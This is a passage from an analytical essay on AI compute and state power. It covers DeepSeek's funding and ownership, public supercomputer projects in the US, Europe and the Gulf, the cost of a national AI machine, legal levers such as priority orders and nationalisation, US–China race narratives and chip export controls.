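DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan in a second round in October. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as two of the largest investors. State money probably played a bigger part this time, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

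Liang would still own most of the company. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* gives a value of more than 350 billion yuan in the first round and 500 billion before the new money in the second. If 350 billion was the value before the first round's 50 billion came in, Liang's share works out as follows:

after the first round: (0.9 × 350 + 20) ÷ 400 ≈ 84%

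after the second round: 84% × 500 ÷ 600 ≈ 70%

This assumes he held exactly 90% at the start and bought nothing in the second round. A planned reorganisation before DeepSeek lists its shares could change the figures, but no outside investor is close to outvoting him.

DeepSeek's choice of chips fits the state's goals better than its ownership does. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* says that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, and the two companies have worked together on programming tools for those chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). A company following a plan to replace Nvidia would do this, but so would any company that couldn't count on buying Nvidia's chips. The choice would be stronger evidence of such a plan if DeepSeek had been free to buy better chips.

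DeepSeek's prices are similarly ambiguous evidence of state coordination. The company made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, which left its output 35 times cheaper than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When it released another cheap model in September, shares of MiniMax and Zhipu fell. If the government had divided the work among chosen companies, it would probably not want one of them to undercut another that city funds had invested in. But the AI Plus policy calls for very wide use of AI, so officials may accept losses at Zhipu if everyone else gets cheaper models.

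A dispute in September 2026 is harder to explain as part of any state plan. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, then using the answers to train their models. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports alleged totals of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days for DeepSeek and more than 23 million between May and July for Moonshot. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests came from engineers working on a case-management system for a city police department and contained police records.

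Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and wants stricter limits on copying, so it benefits if people believe the accusation. But the Chinese regulator took it seriously enough to send officials to both companies' offices to interview executives, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which cites The Information. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek sent Chinese police data to an American company to save money or improve its model, which suggests that it put winning ahead of the state's wishes or didn't expect to be caught.

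The investigation also shows that a private Chinese company has to answer to the state. DeepSeek needs permission for some staff to travel and would need regulators' approval for its planned Shanghai listing. Liang therefore has good reasons to keep officials happy, even though they can't outvote him. He told investors that he would put basic research and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, ahead of short-term profit, and would keep releasing open models. Those are his own stated aims, and the government has so far had reasons to let him pursue them. His control would be better tested if the government told him to stop publishing models he wanted to release.

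### China, the United States and Europe compared

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Company profits, founders and investors, with state funds, vouchers and state customers | Company profits, investors and lenders, with tax breaks and government contracts | Fewer large private investors; public research money and a planned €20 billion fund |
| Ownership of compute | Technology companies, state telecom companies and local governments, in unknown proportions | Mostly the five hyperscalers | American cloud companies, smaller European ones and public supercomputers |
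| Choice of projects | Companies choose their models; the state steers the use of AI and the choice of chips | Companies | Companies, while public bodies choose sites for shared computing |
| Power to halt work | Officials can refuse public release, block chip purchases and sales of companies, and keep staff in the country | Officials can restrict foreign access and stop government purchases | Officials can order a model off the EU market |
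| Refusing or suing | Companies can bargain in private, but have little hope of defeating the central government in court | Companies can refuse and sue, but may lose customers | Companies can withhold products and appeal to EU courts |

Chinese and American AI companies are funded more similarly than is often claimed. ByteDance and Alibaba fund AI much as Meta and Google do, and DeepSeek raised far more from its founder than from China's national AI fund. The American government also owns shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, whereas the Chinese fund bought 0.3% of DeepSeek. Intel doesn't develop frontier models as DeepSeek does, but governments care about chips as well as models.

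American officials have also stopped people from using frontier models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government partly lifted the restriction about two weeks later. Chinese officials were still only discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese companies' models.

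The clearest difference between the two countries is how a company can respond to government demands. In the United States, Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued the government. Its executives could still travel, and the company listed its shares eight months after suing. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies, but the courts operate under Communist Party leadership, and a developer that sued the military would be taking an extraordinary risk.

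Western governments also block foreign takeovers of technology companies, so China's objection to the sale of Manus was not unusual in itself. But the Chinese government kept the founders in the country while officials investigated, which gave it power over them even though the company had moved to Singapore.

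## Could governments regain the lead in computing power?

A rich government could afford the world's largest AI machine, but it would be much harder to win back the majority share of computing power that governments and universities held in 2019. Companies now spend a far larger share of US GDP on AI than the United States ever spent in a year on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Most public programmes aim only to give scientists better machines, and several depend on companies for part of their funding.

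### What is running and what is planned

| Project | AI chips | Cost | Ownership | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge (US) | just over 4,000 | part of a $1 billion deal | Joint: Energy Department and AMD | Running |
| Equinox, Argonne (US) | 10,000 | undisclosed | Joint: Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle | Apparently not open |
| Solstice, Argonne (US) | 100,000 | probably at least $6 billion | Joint, with mostly private money | Announced |
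| JUPITER, Jülich (Germany) | 23,536 | €500 million, including six years of operation | Public | Running |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (UK) | 5,448 | £225 million | Public | Running |
| Five EU AI gigafactories | at least 100,000 H100e each | about €60 billion in total | Joint | Planned |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | up to 600,000 | undisclosed | A company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns | Announced |

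The three running machines together have about 33,000 chips, while the planned projects would have well over a million. Many plans take years to become working machines, if they ever do. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press counted about 2.1 million of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips in public and private projects around the world. Fewer than 5% of these chips were working, and about 80% had only been announced.

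### The US Energy Department's machines

Lux opened to scientists on 16 November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* gives Lux's peak speed as 20 exaflops at 8 bits. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops at that precision, so Lux matches the peak speed of roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1% of Colossus 2.

AMD paid part of the cost of Lux and in return controls around half of the machine's time, leaving about half for the public, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* reports that Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

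Argonne National Laboratory is planning much larger machines. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* introduced Equinox and Solstice, which will both use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but Air Street Press still listed both machines as announced or under installation on 1 July. In November, Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for its new AI programme, which suggests that Equinox still wasn't open.

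If Solstice's chips are as fast as the average chip planned for Colossus 2, Solstice will have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. That is nearly six times as much as El Capitan has, but less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 already had in November.

Argonne doesn't want taxpayers to pay for most of its expansion. In July 2026 it asked companies and universities how they could help finance and use a centre with 100,000 AI chips. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The centre is probably Solstice or a new version of it, since the laboratory, chip supplier and number of chips all match. *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (Washington Technology, 2026) adds that Argonne also wanted to hear from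 organisations that might reserve computing time there.

Pilz and colleagues would probably classify a machine financed this way as mixed or private, so the largest machine planned for a US government laboratory might not add to the public share of computing power.

The Energy Department also plans two machines at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

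### The Genesis Mission and the National AI Research Resource

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. Its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

By July 2026, 20 federal agencies had joined the Genesis Mission and together committed more than $5 billion. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reports that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. The National Science Foundation (NSF) promised over $400 million for 20 test beds, where researchers can try out AI in experiments, and $100 million for datasets. So a good deal of the money will go to things other than chips.

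Some of the funding for Genesis isn't new. The $320 million that the Energy Department announced in December 2025 included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

Companies have promised nearly half as much as the agencies. In October 2026, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Scientists can use a company's computers until their credits run out, so Genesis can give public researchers much more computing power while companies keep the hardware.

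The National AI Research Resource works similarly on a smaller scale. The NSF has run it as a pilot since January 2024, giving academics time on machines that federal agencies and companies provide. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, which is about two months of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX at the original price.

### Europe and Britain

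JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer and the only one there to exceed an exaflop on the TOP500's 64-bit test, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). The Jülich Supercomputing Centre runs it for EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. EuroHPC paid half the cost, and the German federal and state governments paid the rest.

Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips, 8.5 times as many as JUPITER. The counts are comparable because JUPITER's chips are from the same generation as the H100. Isambard-AI, which the British government paid for and the University of Bristol runs, has less than 3% as many chips as Colossus 1. Britain has also promised £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

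The EU is building a network of smaller "AI factories" for researchers and local companies. One of them, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, will have a €55 million machine funded by EuroHPC, the German government and the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to HPE, which is building the machine.

Only the planned gigafactories would approach the size of the companies' machines, and private investors would have to supply about two thirds of the money. Five gigafactories of the minimum size would together have 500,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe, including those owned by companies, seemed to have less computing power combined than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

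### Sovereign AI in the Gulf and elsewhere

Governments are announcing AI projects faster than before. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 185 projects as of June 2026. It includes only projects that a government ties to national interests and supports with substantial public money. Of these, 59% are infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

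The number of projects is a poor indicator of their size. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the money governments have disclosed, and few countries outside the top ten have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. CNAS also warns that its totals combine money already spent with planned spending and early promises.

Even a large budget may not buy many chips. Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud is already running and has a budget of $3.54 billion, but the tracker lists just over 4,000 Nvidia chips for it. That is more than $800,000 per chip, so the budget must cover much more than hardware.

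The Gulf's biggest projects are company sites with strong state backing. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, which plans to install up to 600,000 chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Each state can influence its project through its investments, but foreign companies may use much of the computing power.

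South Korea's programme also combines public and private machines. Air Street Press lists it at 260,000 Blackwell chips, but the government says only about 50,000 are for the public sector. Companies such as Samsung and Hyundai will get most of the rest.

Nearly all of these countries depend on American technology. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three fifths of the projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Even a government that owns a data centre outright may still need the US government's permission to get chips for it.

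Some countries have built much more public computing power than the size of their economies would suggest. In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, Raffel (2026) compared the 16-bit speed of about 80 public computing clusters with the GDP of the countries that host them. The United States, Finland, Switzerland, Italy and Germany were well above the trend, the last four because of one large machine each. Canada was on the trend line, but a planned CA$980 million programme could raise it to the level of these countries.

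Raffel, a computer scientist, compiled the list from web searches with help from AI models, and says he may have missed some clusters. His comparison shows which governments invest heavily relative to their income, but a country can do well on it and still be far behind the companies. He estimates that Canada's money would buy around 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Together, those would have the 16-bit speed of about 22,500 H100s, or 2% of Colossus 2.

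### What would a national project cost?

Three of the projects suggest a price per H100 equivalent for a large AI machine. The price was about $35,000 for Colossus 1. Raffel's estimate for Canada works out to about US$32,000, and Argonne's plan works out to about $24,000 if the first $6 billion pays for the whole machine. The table uses the highest and lowest of these prices to calculate the cost of three possible goals.

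| Goal | H100e | Cost at $24,000 each | Cost at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Colossus 2 as of November 2026 | 1.1 million | $26 billion | $39 billion |
| Match the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | $42 billion | $61 billion |
| Match what the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 | 14 million | $336 billion | $490 billion |

At these prices, the EU's €60 billion would buy two to three million H100e, four to six times the minimum for five gigafactories. The sites may therefore be much larger than the minimum, or a large part of the money may go to buildings and power supplies.

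The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US output in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be about $134 billion, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure that $670 billion is about 2% of US output. One year of that spending could pay for a machine to match Colossus 2 and all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It would pay for between a quarter and two fifths of the compute the hyperscalers owned.

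Private spending quickly passed this level. In 2023, 0.4% of US output was about $110 billion, more than twice Nvidia's data-centre sales for the year, so a government willing to spend that much could have outbid every company for AI chips. Epoch AI now estimates that AI capital expenditure is approaching 3% of US GDP, about seven times the peak share of either historical project. This slightly understates the gap, because the historical projects' budgets included wages and other running costs, which capital expenditure leaves out.

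A government would also be chasing a moving target. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a machine that takes two years to build would have to be almost 11 times as large as Colossus 2 to take first place:

1.1 million × 2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11.8 million H100e

At Argonne's price, that would cost about $284 billion. But the price should fall. At the growth rates Pilz and colleagues found for the leading company machines, a dollar buys about 1.33 times as much speed each year. After two more years at that rate, the cost would be about $160 billion, or $80 billion a year. The United States could therefore own the largest machine in the world for a smaller share of its economic output than it spent on Apollo at the program's peak. Supplying the machine with perhaps ten gigawatts of electricity might be harder than funding it.

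Owning the world's most powerful machine wouldn't give governments back the majority of computing power. The world's stock of AI compute grew by about 13 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI found, according to ITPro, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 would reach about 33 million H100e. At the prices above, $134 billion would buy 12–17% of that. A government that spent this much every year would still fall further behind the companies unless its budget grew as quickly as theirs.

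A government trying to regain the lead would also compete with the hyperscalers for scarce parts. ITPro partly attributes the record low number of new TOP500 systems to a shortage of memory and other components caused by the hyperscalers' heavy buying. Even a government with plenty of money might wait a long time for its order.

### Renting

A government that wants computing power quickly can rent it. Renting as much as OpenAI did in 2025 would have cost the US government less than three times what it awarded for AI in 2024. The government would choose what to run, just as Anthropic does at Colossus 1. The Energy Department's deal with Oracle already includes some rented capacity, which the department's scientists can use while they wait for Equinox and Solstice.

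By law, federal agencies generally can't promise money before Congress has approved it. A data centre's owner would prefer a tenant who can sign for many years, as Anthropic did, so an agency that depends on annual budgets may have to pay more or accept a lease that either side can end early. Classified work also needs secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which an ordinary commercial data centre may not have.

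Renting gives a government control only while the lease lasts. It also doesn't provide people who can train a frontier model. A national laboratory that rented as many chips as OpenAI uses would still have to hire researchers away from OpenAI or its competitors, which can offer shares worth far more than a government salary.

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to fill orders for national defence before other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses this power for military equipment. Most of its priority orders carry a "DO" rating, and the most urgent carry a "DX" rating, which puts them ahead of DO orders.

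The government could use a priority order to make Nvidia supply a national laboratory first, or to make a cloud company serve a public project before its commercial customers. The government would still have to pay, and the cloud company would still own its machines. The Act protects a company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

Priority orders have several limits:

- A company can generally refuse an order for something it doesn't normally sell, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms. The government would therefore have a stronger case for demanding existing chips or cloud services than for demanding a new kind of model.
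- The Act doesn't bind manufacturers in other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make most of them.
- To control how a scarce product is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that defence needs it and can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption.
- Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

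Above all, a priority order moves chips from one buyer to another without producing more. Companies would hardly notice if the government took enough chips for a machine like Solstice, but taking millions would delay the American developers that the government presumably wants to keep ahead of foreign competitors.

The government can also use the Act to collect information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

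### Nationalisation

The US government can't take over an AI company on the president's orders alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress.

Congress can authorise the president to take control of private infrastructure. In December 1917, during the First World War, President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. The government paid the owners for the use of the railways and returned them in 1920. A wartime government might do something similar with data centres.

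The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are each worth trillions of dollars, and much of that value comes from businesses the government would have no use for, so buying the companies would cost far more than building new machines. Taking only their data centres would be cheaper, but many businesses, hospitals and public agencies rely on the cloud services they host, and the government would have to keep serving them or find them another supplier.

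A government that seized a company's data centers would also need its staff, and it couldn't force researchers to stay. Those who left could join a competitor or go abroad, and the government might end up with the largest computers but a laboratory that no longer produced the best models.

Most other countries have little to nationalise. A European government that took over an American company's data centres would get only the machines on its own territory and would depend on the United States for replacement chips.

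Governments can also gain influence over a company without taking it over. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The government could demand this because the companies needed its approval. A developer that wants federal land for a data centre, or a licence to export chips to one abroad, could face a similar demand. Such a veto would let the government block plans it disliked, but wouldn't give it any computing power of its own.

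### The proposal for a Manhattan-style programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to build artificial general intelligence.

The commission proposed two main steps. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related orders the DX rating, which would help the project get chips before other buyers.

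The original Manhattan Project relied on companies too. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, but the government owned them and decided what they would produce. The commission's proposal didn't require the government to own the machines or the models. If Congress only paid companies to build more, the companies' share of computing power would rise along with public spending. To get the kind of control it had in the 1940s, the government would need contracts that gave it ownership of the machines, or at least the right to decide how companies used them.

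The proposal has no legal force, and the commission didn't estimate its cost. Genesis is the closest the United States has come to such a programme, and the executive order that created it compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The agencies have committed just over $5 billion, about 4% of what the United States would spend in one year today if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of economic output.

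## Does rivalry between states drive the companies?

Governments could drive AI development without owning the computers. If officials believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others, they can shield companies from regulation, help them get land and electricity, and object if they slow down. The companies would still pay for the work and choose which models to build, but competition between the United States and China would determine how fast they built them.

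### The case for state rivalry

Security gives governments a reason to hurry that is separate from profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a country with superintelligent AI might be able to find its enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But officials could want their own country to develop superintelligent AI first even if they aren't sure of the danger.

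American governments of both parties have talked this way. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

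This belief protects companies because anyone who proposes a limit has to show that it won't help China. Chatham House, a British think tank, says opponents often reject calls for a slowdown on these grounds. The Justice Department also cited national security when it sided with xAI over the gas turbines in Mississippi.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity. He predicted that the US government would not leave superintelligence to start-ups and would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the laboratories and cloud companies might join through defence contracts or a joint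 venture, so outright nationalisation wouldn't be necessary.

That deadline hasn't passed, but in late 2026 such a project still looked distant. The Genesis Mission is mainly a programme for scientists, and the Pentagon's agreements with four developers were worth at most $200 million each. No official decides which model OpenAI or Google trains next. Aschenbrenner expected the government to draw in the leading laboratories, but the Pentagon has shut Anthropic out of its work. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force could grow into such a project, but it would have to change a great deal in two years.

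Aschenbrenner thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to do more safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. China might attack before the United States finished, and Washington would then have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want strict safety rules, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting them.

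### Who gains from talk of a race?

Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion. Critics of the race story argue that many of its promoters profit from it, though Aschenbrenner may believe what he wrote.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave had already warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

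One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which gives several examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
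- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, though he gave other reasons.
- OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

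China's published plans also don't fit well with the idea of a race between states. The AI Plus policy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project following the American model of AI development would need to do.

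A government can keep its most important aims out of published plans. China also restricts AI researchers' travel and is trying to replace Nvidia's chips, so it clearly considers the technology strategic. "Fiction" is a better description of the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence than of the broader rivalry over chips, exports and military uses.

The story that rivalry between states drives AI development can be true even if companies benefit from telling it. Companies have also used it to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip sales to China, whereas Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Officials have to choose between these policies, so they do more than listen to the industry's lobbying.

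### Strong companies and nervous governments

Some writers think states and companies drive each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, describes both as feeling they must build AI quickly to survive.

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between East and West. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He also thinks rivalry between states has contributed to the companies' rise, because states outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. If he is right, competition between governments strengthens companies even when no government intends it.

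The political analyst Ian Bremmer says that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal quotes him and adds that the companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content.

That kind of sovereignty is much weaker at home. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone. A small country that relies on Claude has no comparable power over the company. Segal thinks the Communist Party firmly controls China's technology companies, although their interests don't always match the state's.

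A separate Chatham House paper on the AI market notes that investors increasingly doubt that frontier AI will earn the promised returns. Such doubts would ordinarily lead to spending cuts, but the paper argues that security concerns may keep spending high for longer, because governments would come under pressure to support the market. A crash might instead shift attention to cheaper open models.

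In this account, state rivalry protects companies from a fall in investment, but it needn't have caused the rise in investment. That protection hasn't been tested yet, because the largest companies got through the October 2026 fall in technology shares without a government rescue.

### Did the money or the policy come first?

If governments started the investment boom, their main policies should have come before it, and some did. In 2017, China published its plan to lead the world in AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia's AI-related sales grew rapidly in 2023.

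Neither policy gave American companies money to build data centres. The chip controls took customers away from Nvidia and may have left more chips for American buyers, but those buyers still needed their own reasons to buy them. Direct government demand was small. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That increase of about $1 billion would have paid for about a seventh of Colossus 1.

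The policies that most clearly helped American companies build data centres came after their expansion was under way. Biden opened federal land to data centres in January 2025, and Trump published his AI Action Plan that July. By then, four American companies were on their way to spending $410 billion on capital projects in a single year. They may have been counting on future government help, but the leading company-owned computers had been growing faster than public ones since 2019, when few officials were promising such help.

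The order of events is less informative in China because the national AI fund, DeepSeek's R1 model and Alibaba's three-year investment plan all appeared in January and February 2025. Any of these could have influenced the others, and large investments take longer than a month to plan.

### Would American companies race without China?

Even if no Chinese organisation had been able to build a frontier model, Google would still have had to worry about ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI about Gemini 3 in 2025. The leading American laboratories would still be only a few months apart. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the existing race as "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

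If instead Chinese companies kept competing and only one American laboratory remained, that laboratory would probably still hurry, because it would face Moonshot's strong models and DeepSeek's low prices. But a cheap competitor takes customers whatever country it comes from. This is competition between companies in different countries, which can exist without rivalry between their governments.

Without China as a rival, the political argument would change. Opponents of Amodei's proposed waiting period could no longer say that it would help a hostile power. Anthropic would also lose one of its reasons for continuing, since Amodei often argues that authoritarian states must not get the most powerful AI first. American companies would probably still race, but they would find limits harder to resist and might accept them more readily.

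### Export controls

Governments have had their clearest effect on AI companies by controlling who can buy chips. Since 2022, the main American decisions have tightened these controls at some times and loosened them at others.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market |
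| January 2025 | Biden publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap chip sales to many other countries |
| April 2025 | Trump requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stops its sales to China |
| July–August 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government gets 25% |
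| November 2026 | Trump restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad |

The two deals with Nvidia fit poorly with the idea that Washington puts the race first, because a chip is just as useful to a Chinese laboratory after Nvidia has paid the US government a share of the price. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Action Plan carried the slogan "Winning the Race" while the administration was letting H20 sales resume, which annoyed national security experts. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

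Trump's advisers had a different idea of what winning meant. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, wanted the world to run on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes the conditions on H200 sales as a source of American leverage. Nvidia's lobbying was consistent with this strategy, so it is hard to tell how much the company persuaded the government and how much the two already agreed.

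China has also limited the trade. UTS (2025) describes how the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected security problem with its chips, which the company denied. Beijing later discouraged purchases of the H200. Nvidia therefore needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments, and at times Beijing wanted Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia.

The November 2026 rule deals with the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence if a data centre will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

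TPP of one chip: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000

chips allowed without a licence: 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

That is less than 0.4% of Colossus 1's chip count. The limit also applies across linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of ten connected sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts.

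Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips too, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* says American companies operating in these countries are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The new rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) had predicted that a retreat from the Diffusion Rule would benefit Singapore and Malaysia, but both now face restrictions again.

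Officials disagreed about how strict to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, had not blacklisted it. Megaspeed says it follows the law. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule themselves. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said that Commerce's export-control bureau had always written its own rules before.

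### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers seem to have less computing power than they want. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits China's small and falling share of the world's AI compute.

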